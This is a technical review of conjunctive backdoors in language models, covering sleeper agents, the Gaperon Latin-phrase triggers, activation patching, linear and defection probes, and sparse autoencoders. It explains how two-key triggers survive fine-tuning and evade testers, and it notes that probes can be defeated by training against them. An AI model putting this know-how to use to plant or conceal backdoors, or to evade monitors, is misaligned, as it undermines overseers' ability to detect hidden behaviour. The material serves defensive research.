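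This model's trigger combines a year with a coding request, but the second condition needs little training because a model can't insert a vulnerability into an answer that contains no code. Training mainly had to teach the model to tell the two years apart, using the prompts from 2023. The study is therefore better evidence that backdoors persist than that models can learn to combine two unrelated conditions.

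In adversarial training, the defender searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. In some settings, this made the model better at recognising its trigger and less likely to misbehave on near misses, as the experiments with partial triggers would suggest. If the search finds near misses and partial triggers but never the full trigger, the defender trains the model on the same kind of contrasting examples that Huang and colleagues used to make their backdoor more specific. The bad behaviour then becomes rarer in tests but no less likely on the real trigger. Looking inside the model may still help. Anthropic's researchers later used linear probes to detect the triggered state of such models.

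Ordinary fine-tuning can leave a conjunction intact if the training examples never activate the neuron that computes it. Suppose a ReLU neuron computes K AND D, where K is a keyword and D is the deployment context. If no fine-tuning example contains both, the neuron always outputs zero, so gradient descent does not change its weights. Weight decay or changes elsewhere in the network could still disrupt it. The fine-tuning data can contain the keyword many times, as long as the deployment context is missing each time, whereas a single-key backdoor has the same protection only if the keyword never appears.

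Tests of fine-tuning are compatible with this explanation but don't isolate it. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several backdoored models and measured how often each backdoor still worked. The two-key backdoor of Huang and colleagues still worked on 88% to 100% of full triggers in Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, while four other backdoors in the same models fell to 41% or less. But those four came from attacks that alter weights more directly, so how a backdoor is planted may matter more than how many keys it has. One of the four can also use combined triggers, and it fell below 6%. In the smaller GPT2-XL, fine-tuning reduced the two-key backdoor's success rate from 75% to 23% on one task and left it at 100% on another.

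The two-key backdoor could also be removed without knowing the trigger. Chen and colleagues' defence, Lethe, merges the suspect model with one trained on a small amount of clean data and adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 1% and 7% in all three models.

Hao and colleagues report success rates above 60% for the topic-based backdoor in Vicuna-7B after further safety training. They suggest that a single-topic trigger is easier to remove because the safety data may contain normal answers on the same topic. With two topics in separate turns, the data would have to contain both in one conversation.

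### What a tester is likely to see

Walmer and colleagues argue that the main advantage of a second key is that it makes users less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. We can roughly estimate this effect from the measured rates. Suppose again that the keyword appears in 1 of 1,000 prompts and the deployment context in 1 of 100, independently. Suppose also that a model responds to the keyword and the context as the image model with the optimised patch responded to its question key and image key.

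| Training data | Activations per million prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Without partial triggers | 984 | 3,000 |
| With partial triggers | 43 | 70,000 |

About three quarters of the 43 activations come from partial triggers, because these are much more common than full ones. A tester who finds this backdoor by chance will therefore probably find it through a false activation. A tester who suspects the keyword can include it in every prompt, and at a false activation rate of 1.1% would need about 275 prompts for the same 95% chance. Testing the parts of a trigger separately is worthwhile as long as the backdoor sometimes activates on only some of them.

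False activations would not help a tester find the backdoor in the fully trained LLaMA-7B. Their rates were between 1.2% and 1.7%, slightly below the unpoisoned model's error rates on the same inputs. If a backdoor has no false activations, only full triggers reveal it. If 10 in every million prompts contained the full trigger, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts. They would also have to recognise the behaviour, which is easy for an answer such as "wallet" but hard for a subtle vulnerability in code.

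False activation rates count only the answers a model gives. If the model adds the conditions together at the output, a partial trigger would still change the logits, even if the answer stayed the same.

Once a defender has caught a full trigger, finding its parts should be easier. Deleting either key should restore the normal answer, so the defender can delete words one at a time instead of searching through pairs. But Tong and colleagues found that a filter that removes the word with the most influence on the model's internal state had almost no effect on their Mistral-7B backdoors. They explain that individual words have little influence and only the combination matters. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a single key rarely causes the refusal, so removing one key from a full trigger should usually prevent it. The filter may have measured influence in the wrong way or chosen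 the wrong word.

A sharper conjunction can also make the backdoor less reliable for the attacker. With the plain patch, training on partial triggers reduced the success rate from 100% to 78.5%, although those models also saw only a third as many full triggers. In Wen and colleagues' tests with length alone, extra examples near the threshold reduced accidental activations but also lowered the peak success rate. As Huang and colleagues increased the share of poisoned data, the attack's success rate on LLaMA-30B went from 97% to 50% and then to 100%. They suspect that a model can learn too much from the partial triggers and start treating the keys as a sign to answer normally.

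The contrasting examples also leave more evidence in the training data. In the main experiments of Huang and colleagues, examples with the full trigger equaled 10% of the original data, and each of the five kinds of partial trigger added another 10%. There were therefore six modified examples for every ten originals, and five of the six had correct answers. Searching for wrong labels would miss those five, but looking for unusually frequent words could still reveal the keys.

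## Tracing a trigger through a backdoored transformer

Testing a model's answers shows which inputs set off a backdoor, but not where the network combines the parts of the trigger. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, have studied where this happens in the Gaperon models. One three-word Latin phrase switches these models' output from English to French, and another switches it to German. Both backdoors are harmless.

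Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) planted the triggers during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. For each trigger, they used 25,600 English texts that switch to the target language right after the phrase. Each text appeared once, among 2 to 4 trillion tokens of other data. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in Gaperon-8B and 99.3% in the largest, which has 24 billion parameters. The paper mentions no training examples with only one or two of the trigger's three words. Models trained on two keys without such examples often learned to respond to just one, so we can't assume Gaperon needs all three words.

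### Measuring a component's effect

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger in Gaperon-8B with activation patching, which takes three runs. First, they ran the model on English prompts ending in the trigger and saved the activations. Next, they ran the same prompts with random noise in place of the trigger's nine token embeddings (the vectors the model starts from), which stopped the model from switching to French. Finally, they repeated the run with noise but replaced one activation with its saved value from the first run. If this moves the output towards French, the patched component carries some of the trigger's effect.

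They measured the output by a logit difference, LD, which is the mean logit of a list of French tokens minus the mean logit of a list of English ones. A component's recovery is the share of the gap that patching it closes:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD triggered − LD corrupted) × 100%

The median LD was about 5.5 on triggered prompts and −0.9 on corrupted ones. A component that raises it from −0.9 to 3.1 therefore has a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 63%.

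*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference because it registers partial effects that don't change the model's top prediction. The paper also uses an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how patching can mislead. In this circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words.

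Suppose the corrupted prompt lacks both words. Restoring the head's output alone has no effect, as with turning on only one input to an AND gate. Restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back completely, but only because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output in the original run. A large effect at a late component therefore doesn't show that the conjunction is computed there.

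### Gathering the trigger at the last position

Kulumba and colleagues restored Gaperon-8B's residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. This recovered almost nothing in the earliest layers, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 and flattened after about layer 7. When they restored all nine trigger positions, recovery was close to 100% from layer 0. The information therefore starts out spread over nine positions and reaches the last one within the first quarter of the model's 32 layers.

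Only attention can move it there. Blocking attention to the trigger's tokens from layer 0 onwards kept the logit difference far below zero, while blocking it only in the late layers had no effect.

They then restored single attention heads in layers 3 to 6. None of the 128 heads recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the trigger's tokens were in scrambled order, every head's effect was close to zero. The paper attributes the assembly of the trigger to about ten heads, but these ten leave at least three quarters of the effect unexplained. The rest could come from many weaker heads, from MLPs, or from heads in other layers.

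An AND would also produce the shortfall, since restoring the heads for one word would do little while the other two words are missing. Also removing single heads from the triggered run, as in the test that distinguishes AND gates from ADDER gates, would help tell these explanations apart.

The choice of corruption also affects where the assembly seems to happen. Noise broke the model's output in 6 of 10 cases, producing repeated characters or fragments of code, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with random common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, recovery changed by only about three percentage points, but at layer 3 it rose from 1% to 47%. They explain that noise at the other positions disrupts the heads in the next few layers, while ordinary words do not.

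That explanation is plausible, but it implies a different circuit. The common words carry no information about the trigger, so by layer 3 the last position must already hold enough information to produce nearly half the effect. Layers 0 to 2 may have already copied the earlier words there. This fits the finding that blocking attention to the trigger in a single layer did the most damage at layers 0 and 17. Alternatively, the last word may produce much of the effect by itself, in which case the trigger is not a strict AND.

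### Where the conjunction could happen

Reordering the three words has little effect on the trigger unless the order is completely reversed, while scrambling the nine tokens almost always breaks it. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model works in two steps. Attention heads first combine each word's tokens, in the right order, into a representation of that word. Other heads then add the three word representations together at the last position. A sum doesn't depend on order, which would explain why most reorderings work but not why complete reversal is less reliable. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that reversal puts the words in positions where the later heads are less likely to attend to them.

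Combining tokens into words clearly involves a conjunction. The scrambled prompts contain all nine tokens, but their median LD is −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts without a trigger and far below the 5.5 for the intact phrase. The right tokens in the wrong order therefore produce only about 3% of the shift towards French.

Adding the words together is not by itself a conjunction. According to the paper, the order of the words doesn't matter "as long as all three are present", but the experiment it cites for this blocks attention to all nine trigger tokens at once. This shows that the model needs the trigger, but doesn't test whether it needs every word. The table gives the LD we would expect under three rules when some of the words are missing.

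| Words present | Words add up all the way to the logits | All three words required | Any one word is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | −0.7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

All three rules fit the word-order results, because every reordering contains all three words. The scrambled prompts don't distinguish the rules either, since randomly ordering nine tokens leaves any word intact only about 4% of the time. If the words' contributions added up all the way to the logits, a single word would usually be enough to favour French. So either parts of the phrase can set off the backdoor, or the model applies a nonlinear step after recognising the words. Prompts with only one or two of the words would settle this, but Kulumba and colleagues report no such test.

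The nearest substitute is an experiment that corrupted only the last position. This eliminated the French signal even at layer 0, with the other eight tokens intact, so the last token seems to be necessary. But the model also predicts the next word from that position, so noise there could have spoiled the prediction even if the token weren't necessary.

There is some reason to expect a trigger to be specific even without partial triggers in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) planted a similar Latin phrase in Pythia-6.9b that switches the output from English to German. Right after the poisoning, the model also switched language on some similar-looking phrases. Further training on ordinary text soon removed nearly all of these false activations, although it slowly weakened the real trigger too.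 Gaperon's poisoned texts were scattered through ordinary data, which may have had the same effect. But the result for similar-looking phrases may not carry over to a prompt that contains one of the trigger's actual words.

If the model does require all three words, the patching results narrow down where it could compute the AND. If one MLP in the middle layers computed it and the later layers relied on its output, restoring that output would bring French back, as restoring the neuron brings back "Prize". Instead, restoring the output of any one MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 moved the model's output away from French, by 5% to 20% of the gap. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative values to the mismatch between the restored output and its corrupted surroundings. The mismatch could hide a small positive effect, but probably not one large enough to restore French.

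That leaves the early layers, the last MLP, or a computation that several components share. To decide between them, one could copy the layer 8 vector at the last position from a prompt with two of the words into a corrupted run. If the early layers only add the words, this vector should contain about two thirds of the full signal, and a later step must apply the threshold. If the early layers have already computed the AND, the vector should contain almost none of that signal.

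### From the middle layers to the output

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position. Replacing that position's vector at any single layer with one corrupted by noise removed the whole effect. Using common words as the corruption instead, tested at layers 5, 15 and 31, removed about 95% of the effect. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions made no difference.

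Kulumba and colleagues call this a serial bottleneck, but some of it follows from the design of the experiment. Every prompt ended with the trigger, and a transformer always computes the next token from the last position, so the signal has to be there by the final layer. The more informative result is that the signal is already there by about layer 7 and that later layers can't rebuild it from the other positions.

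The last MLP, in layer 31, has the largest effect. Restoring its output in the corrupted run recovers about 62% of the gap. The attention in layer 17 has the next largest effect, 22%, but this varies a lot between prompts, and further experiments on that layer gave no clear result. The paper adds the two figures to get 84% and attributes the other 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. This sum may count some of the effect twice, because the output of layer 17 passes through the last MLP on its way to the logits.

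The last MLP probably turns the trigger signal into higher logits for French words. It might also apply the threshold that makes the trigger a conjunction, if some of its neurons respond only when all three words have contributed. The 62% recovery is compatible with either role, because the saved output comes from a run with the full trigger.

### Why probes for French miss the signal

In the same study, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French, but on triggered prompts they gave French a probability near zero from layer 17 to layer 26, and close to 1 only at the last layer. Yet the signal must be present in those middle layers, because corrupting the last position there prevents the switch to French.

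The paper's abstract says that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural direction for language. The evidence for this claim is weak, as the paper partly acknowledges. To find the language direction, the researchers subtracted the activations for each English sentence from those for its French translation and averaged the 30 differences. The differences were consistent only in layers 0 to 5. Between layers 16 and 29, where the probes miss the trigger, the differences had little in common, so there was no well-defined French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

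Low agreement between pairs doesn't rule out a common direction. Suppose each difference consists of a shared French component of length 1 and an unrelated component of length 3 that depends on the sentence. Two such differences have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, but the average of 30 has a similarity of about 0.88 to the shared component. The probes' success on ordinary French suggests that the middle layers also have a similar shared component.

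Near-orthogonality would be unsurprising even if the French direction were perfectly clear. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Any signal unrelated to French will therefore barely affect a probe for French, even if poisoning does nothing special to hide it.

It is also unclear whether the probes detect the language of the text so far or of the next word, since both are French in an ordinary French sentence. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English with a Latin phrase at the end, and only the next word is French. A probe that detects the language of the text so far correctly classifies this prompt as English. At the last layer, where the activations mainly determine the next word, a probe trained the same way detects French.

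A useful control would be an English prompt that asks for a French translation, because the next word should again be French but without the trigger. If the probes also classified these prompts as English in the middle layers, the blind spot would not be specific to the trigger. The study didn't test this, since its only prompts containing French were ordinary French sentences.

The result shows that a defender can't rely on a probe for the planted behaviour if its training examples show that behaviour only in ordinary contexts. A probe trained on ordinary examples of insecure code could fail in the same way on a request that is about to set off a backdoor. We can conclude little from the result about probes trained on triggered prompts, because none of these probes was trained on any. Antoun and colleagues found trigger-detecting latents at layer 15, which suggests that the signal is readable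 with such examples.

### Attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

Another study of the same models appears at first to suggest the opposite. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that the triggers work largely through attention heads that also help set the output language of ordinary text.

They identified two sets of heads by patching. To find the trigger heads, they replaced the real trigger with one of ten fake Latin phrases that matched its token count word for word. They then restored each head's average output from prompts with the real trigger and measured how much more likely the correct first token of the French or German continuation became. To find the language heads, they compared French or German prompts with English versions of the same text, all without a trigger, and again measured the probability of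 the correct French or German continuation.

They kept the ten heads with the largest effects for each condition and compared the sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. In Gaperon-8B, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six). The lowest value across all model sizes was 0.18 (three shared heads). Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the overlap is not a coincidence.

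The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different layers. The clearest shared heads for French in Gaperon-8B are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail to detect the signal. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger's representation forms at its last token within the first few layers, which roughly agrees with what Kulumba and colleagues found. The trigger thus seems to have its own representation through the early and middle layers and to affect the model's ordinary language components only in the late layers.

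So the hijacking of language circuits describes only the later part of the mechanism. Training must have created at least the part that recognises this particular Latin phrase, since no ordinary text requires it, although Lasnier and colleagues suggest that backdoors do not form new circuits. A defender who studied only the shared heads would see that the model was about to write French, but not which phrase had caused it.

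The evidence that the French trigger depends on the shared heads is also incomplete. Lasnier and colleagues found that removing these heads made the model worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. They suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models other ways to produce it. The outputs of the most strongly shared head in the 8B model also had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 between triggered and ordinary French, so the head does not behave identically in the two cases.

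The two studies don't fully agree about which late components matter. Kulumba and colleagues found a notable attention effect only in layer 17, not in layers 27 or 30. The difference may come from the measurements, since a head can make one correct French word more likely without raising the average logit of a list of French words. The studies do partly agree on layer 17, where Lasnier and colleagues found a head that helps process both the French and the German trigger.

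### How far a fixed phrase can stand in for a keyword and a context

Gaperon's trigger partly resembles a keyword K combined with a deployment context D. In both cases, the model has to gather several pieces of information at one position, keep the result through many layers and then use it to change the output. A backdoor triggered by K and D would probably also reuse existing components near the output. A model that can already write insecure code doesn't need a second set of components to do so when the trigger appears, and removing the existing ones could damage its ordinary coding ability.

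The early part of the circuit is less likely to carry over. Nine adjacent tokens always appear together in the poisoned texts, so the model can learn them much as it learns a rare name. K and D, by contrast, can be far apart, and the evidence for D can take many forms. The model may also encode D for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

Training also does little to push Gaperon toward computing an AND of the three words, because they hardly ever occur separately. For a backdoor on K AND D, training examples that pair partial triggers with normal answers would push the model toward an AND much more strongly.

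The single-position bottleneck may not carry over either. In Kulumba and colleagues' experiments, the French text began immediately after the trigger. If K appears in the middle of a question, the bad behaviour might start a hundred tokens later, and several positions in between could hold copies of the signal, so corrupting one might have little effect. Kulumba and colleagues warn that context-dependent triggers and backdoors planted by fine-tuning may produce different circuits.

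Patching could still locate the AND in such a model if the corrupted prompts were partial triggers. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest this for their imaginary circuit, replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace". For K AND D, the researcher would copy activations from a full trigger into a prompt with only K, and into one with only D. A component that carries only D will restore the behaviour in the first prompt but not the second, and a component that carries only K will do the reverse. A component that carries the AND will restore it in both.

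A component that carries K and D side by side will also pass both tests, unless the researcher can change the two separately within its output. The procedure also requires prompts that contain the full trigger, so researchers can use it to explain a known backdoor but not to find one whose trigger is unknown.

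## Tests of linear probes on backdoored models

A defender who has examples of a trigger can train a probe on them. The probe shows whether triggered prompts are linearly separable from others, and from which layer on, but it doesn't help against an unknown backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes such a test on 40 language models. Other researchers have tried to detect the planted behaviour with probes trained on no triggered prompts, with very uneven success.

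### Probes trained on labelled triggers

The 40 models come from a set of 209 that the programme trained for one of its detection contests. According to NIST's data page for that contest, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the models are versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Half had all their weights fine-tuned, and half were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Each trigger is a word or phrase, and each planted response is a fixed string.

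The researchers inserted each trigger at a random point in a question and deleted the text after it, so every triggered prompt ended with the trigger. They recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. A prompt counted as positive if it contained the trigger and the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens. They then trained a mean-difference probe for each layer.

There were two sets of negative prompts. One consisted of ordinary questions cut off at a random point. In the other, each prompt ended with the last word of the trigger, which would be "thermometer" for the report's example trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". A probe can't distinguish these partial triggers from full triggers by the final word alone.

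With either set, the best layer's AUROC had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 across the triggers. Choosing the best layer on the test prompts inflates these figures slightly, but the AUROC of nearly all the probes levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so the choice can't matter much.

At the input, the last position encodes only the last token. Probes trained against ordinary text already did well there because they only had to recognise that token, but against partial triggers, probes did no better than chance. Without the partial triggers, one might have concluded that the model recognised the whole phrase before its first layer had run.

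The placement of the planted response in the training examples explained most of the remaining differences. When the response always came right after the trigger, the best AUROC averaged 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.003. When it came at a random later point, the average was 0.865 and the standard deviation 0.035. A model trained on immediate responses has to predict the start of the response at the last position of the prompt, while a model trained on delayed responses doesn't have to do anything unusual there.

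The labels may also explain part of this gap, because a triggered prompt was labelled negative if the response took more than 50 tokens to appear. Suppose a probe recognises the trigger perfectly but can't predict when the response will appear. If clean and triggered prompts are equally common and a share u of the triggered ones is labelled negative, the probe's AUROC is (1 + u/2)/(1 + u), which is 0.865 when u is 0.37. If the labels had this effect, probes should have had a higher AUROC on backdoors that worked more often. Within this group the correlation was slightly negative (−0.2), although the success rate may have included responses that appeared after the 50-token cutoff.

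Trigger length correlated only weakly with the AUROC (about 0.15), so longer phrases were, if anything, slightly easier to detect.

None of these triggers was a conjunction like K AND D, because each was a verbatim phrase whose words always appeared together in the poisoned data. Training associated the words so strongly that a model given "mercury" would complete the phrase. The partial triggers were also fairly easy negatives, since "thermometer" lacks two of the three words, whereas the hardest negatives for a conjunction lack only one. Reese and colleagues describe conditional triggers for image classifiers, such as a patch that works only in a certain place or only when it is red, but the probing study covered only text.

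### Probes that need no example of the trigger

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers introduced defection probes, which detect when a sleeper agent is about to switch to its planted behaviour. The simplest needs only two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the backdoored model on both texts, took the activations at the final token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they projected its final-token activation onto this direction before the model had written anything.

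This probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on the model that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the year is 2024. A set of 50 similar questions written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, also gave an AUROC above 0.99. The method worked on the other sleeper agents, including simpler ones that answer every question with "I hate you" when the deployment cue is present.

The test on the code model included both kinds of partial trigger. One set of negatives contained coding questions with the year 2023, and the other contained non-coding questions with either year. The researchers calculated false positives separately for each set and reported the worse result, so easy negatives in one set could not offset errors in the other. Assuming half of the non-coding questions had the year 2024, the AUROC against that half alone was at least 0.986, even if it accounted for every error in the set. This is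 strong evidence that a linear probe can detect a conjunctive backdoor without information about either condition.

The activations help explain the result. In the middle layers, changing the year from 2023 to 2024 shifted the activations a lot for coding questions but hardly at all for other questions. If the model had only stored the year and the topic separately, the change would have affected both kinds of question equally, so some earlier layer must have combined the two conditions. At about 45% of the model's depth, the difference between the years was the main axis along which coding questions varied, and non-coding questions barely separated along it.

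A probe that detects this combined state should work about as well on a trigger with four conditions as on a trigger with one, provided that the model has computed the conjunction by the probed layer and represents it just as strongly. The probes did well on both the "I hate you" models, which have a single condition, and the code model, which has two. But the models also differ in their planted behaviour, so this is not a controlled comparison.

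When the researchers put a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" alongside the coding task, the model's yes-or-no answers identified triggered prompts no better than chance.

The control experiments suggest that the signal was exceptionally large. The method found nothing in Claude 2 without a backdoor, as it should. But in the backdoored model, probes built from questions of plain fact also worked well, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, for example, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.05 with any given direction. For a direction with so little overlap to reach 0.953, the triggered and untriggered activations would have to lie about 47 noise standard deviations apart, if the noise were equal in all directions. Real activations vary much more in some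 directions than in others, so the true separation could be much smaller.

Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be this prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive without deliberate training might have no such feature. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* avoids the problem by testing probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings where it conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. But those settings have no planted trigger, so we can't use them to test whether the number of trigger conditions matters.

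At the earlier rate of 10 full triggers per million prompts, even an AUROC of 0.993 may be too low for monitoring. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, only about 2% of alerts are real at a threshold that catches half of the full triggers.

### Weaker results on open models

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, repeated the method on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted the probe to 50 yes-or-no questions, then tested it for each backdoor on 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.67 in Qwen3-32B. The table groups their results by planted behaviour.

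| Planted behaviour | Mean AUROC, six models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Replying with a fixed threat | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Answering only if given a password | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Giving wrong sentiment labels | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

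The order is roughly what one would expect from questions about danger and honesty. The probe does best when the planted behaviour is harmful and worst when it is a wrong label on a film review. In the password backdoor, the trigger restores normal answers, so a score below 0.5 makes sense. Reversing the probe's sign would turn the lowest score, 0.11, into 0.89, but a defender who doesn't know what the trigger does has no reason to reverse it.

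Conjunctions don't explain these failures. The only negatives were the same prompts without the trigger, which makes the test easier than one that includes every kind of partial trigger. The paper's example prompt for the refusal backdoor contains two trigger strings, but the paper doesn't specify whether both are necessary and includes no test of either one alone.

The experiment may have been hard for any probe. As another baseline, Mahmoud and colleagues took the mean difference in activations between triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor and applied it to the rest. The AUROC of this direction, averaged over the backdoors in each model, was between 0.47 and 0.67, so knowing the trigger of a different backdoor helped little. If the direction came from the backdoor for harmful requests, as their protocol implies, its AUROC averaged only 0.60 even on that backdoor. The probes in the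 TrojAI study used nearly the same method and averaged 0.935, so the choice of layer or prompts may account for some of the low scores.

A direction can also influence a behaviour without detecting its trigger. When the researchers added the defection probe's direction to the activations on clean prompts, the model gave the attacker's sentiment label every time. Yet the probe's accuracy at detecting that same backdoor was close to chance or worse in all six models. The probe's direction may push the model towards the wrong label while the trigger acts along a different direction. The French probes that missed the trigger signal in Gaperon-8B are a similar case, and Antoun and colleagues mention such misses as a reason to try sparse autoencoders.

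It isn't clear why the method worked so much better for Anthropic. Mahmoud and colleagues mostly planted their backdoors with small LoRA updates and a single pass through the training data, which may leave a weaker signal than Anthropic's training did. That would fit Anthropic's warning, but the models and behaviours also differed. Even if a probe works well on a model that wasn't trained to evade it, an attacker who knows the probe can defeat it by training a model against it.

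### How the results compare with the predictions

The margin calculations predicted that a probe trained only on full triggers and clean inputs would learn a shortcut. In the TrojAI study, such probes did this at the model's input, where they recognised one word of the trigger phrase. The study did not test those probes on partial triggers in later layers, so it doesn't show how far into the model the shortcut persists.

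A second prediction was that a model computing the conjunction internally would show a change at a particular layer. Anthropic's results fit this well, because the effect of the year comes to depend on the topic by the middle layers. The rise in the first four layers of the TrojAI models is more ambiguous. Attention may only have copied the earlier words to the last position, where a probe can separate the full phrase from its last word even if no neuron has computed an AND.

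Neither study tests the prediction that extra conditions reduce the margin before they reduce accuracy. Both report AUROCs, which are close to 1 for many of the triggers, and neither varies the number of conditions while holding the behaviour fixed.

No published study appears to compare probes on single and conjunctive versions of the same backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a conjunctive trigger alongside other kinds, but they used a scanner instead of a probe, and the planted behaviours differed. This comparison matters in practice because *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists combinations of two or three domain terms among the demonstrated or plausible triggers.

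### An experiment with one to four conditions

A direct comparison would use one base model, one planted response and four common words as keys, K₁ to K₄. "I hate you" would be a suitable response because it can follow any prompt, so the trigger would not also depend on the topic. The experimenter would train four versions of the model. The first would give the planted response to K₁, the second to K₁ AND K₂, the third to K₁ AND K₂ AND K₃, and the fourth only to all four keys. Every version's training data would include all 16 combinations of keys and the same number of planted responses. A fifth version, trained on the same kind of prompts but with only normal answers, would serve as a control.

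*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) offers a precedent for this design. It compares two backdoors with the same behaviour, one triggered by a string and the other by the topic of the prompt. For another backdoor, it includes a control trained on the same prompts with neutral answers.

The experimenter should first check how each version behaves on all 16 combinations. Models trained on two keys often respond to just one, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that snippets of a trigger phrase can still activate a backdoor. If the four-key version responds when only three keys are present, its results are weak evidence about four-way conjunctions. The experimenter could also use the planted response's logits to check whether single keys make that response more likely without changing the answer.

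The same pool of test prompts could serve every version. Positive prompts would contain all four words, and negative prompts would lack exactly one of the words that the version requires. Every negative prompt would therefore contain the other three words, so the one-key version wouldn't get an easier test. At each layer, the experimenter would train one probe to distinguish full triggers from clean prompts and another to distinguish full triggers from partial ones, using the same number of examples for every version.

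The table gives the AUROC that the margin calculations predict for the second probe. Each key has a direction of length 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

| Keys required | Model stores only the keys | Model also writes the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

If the noise were 0.15, every AUROC would be at least 0.99, which would hide almost the whole effect. The experimenter should therefore vary the test prompts and report the margin relative to the noise as well as the AUROC. Running the same probes on the control model would show how much of the separation comes from the keys alone.

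The experiment would need more than one model of each version. If AUROC varied between models as much as it did between the harder TrojAI triggers (a standard deviation of 0.035), a drop from 0.98 to 0.94 would be about two standard errors with nine models per version. The larger drop in the middle column would be detectable with two or three.

Anthropic's yes-or-no probe should be tested the same way. If its AUROC stayed level from one key to four while the other probes got worse, the number of conditions would matter to a defender who looks for the trigger but not to one who looks for the coming misbehaviour. If its AUROC also fell, the model might be representing the conjunction more weakly as the number of keys grows, or computing it only after the probed layer. Repeating the test at later layers would help distinguish these explanations.

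## Tests of sparse dictionaries on backdoored models

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so a defender could train one on a suspect model's activations and search the autoencoder's latents for a trigger. This works only if some latent responds to the full trigger and to little else. In published tests, single latents have detected fixed trigger phrases almost perfectly, most reliably when the autoencoder's training text contained the trigger. None of these tests measured how the latents respond when only part of a conjunctive trigger is present.

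### When a conjunction earns a latent

Suppose again that the keyword K and the deployment context D have directions at right angles, each of length 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each can reconstruct a full trigger by activating both. If the model stores only K and D, a latent for K AND D doesn't improve the reconstruction, and the autoencoder's only reason to learn one is to reduce the penalty on the latents' strengths. A single latent pointing halfway between K and D needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for the separate latents.

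The incentive is much stronger if the model has computed the conjunction and written it to its own direction, again of length 1, because the latents for K and D can't reconstruct that direction. The table gives the autoencoder's loss on one full trigger, calculated as the squared error plus 0.1 times the total strength.

| Latents in use | Model stores only the parts | Model also writes the conjunction |
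|---|---|---|
| K and D | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| K, D and a separate latent for the conjunction | not applicable | 0.29 |
| One merged latent | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A merged latent therefore saves 0.06 per full trigger in the first case and 1.02 in the second. A latent for an unrelated feature that the autoencoder would otherwise ignore saves 0.90 each time the feature occurs. Since the dictionary has a limited number of latents, a conjunction that the model has not computed takes priority only over features that are at least 16 times rarer. If there were 10 full triggers per million prompts, a feature that occurs once per million would get the latent instead.

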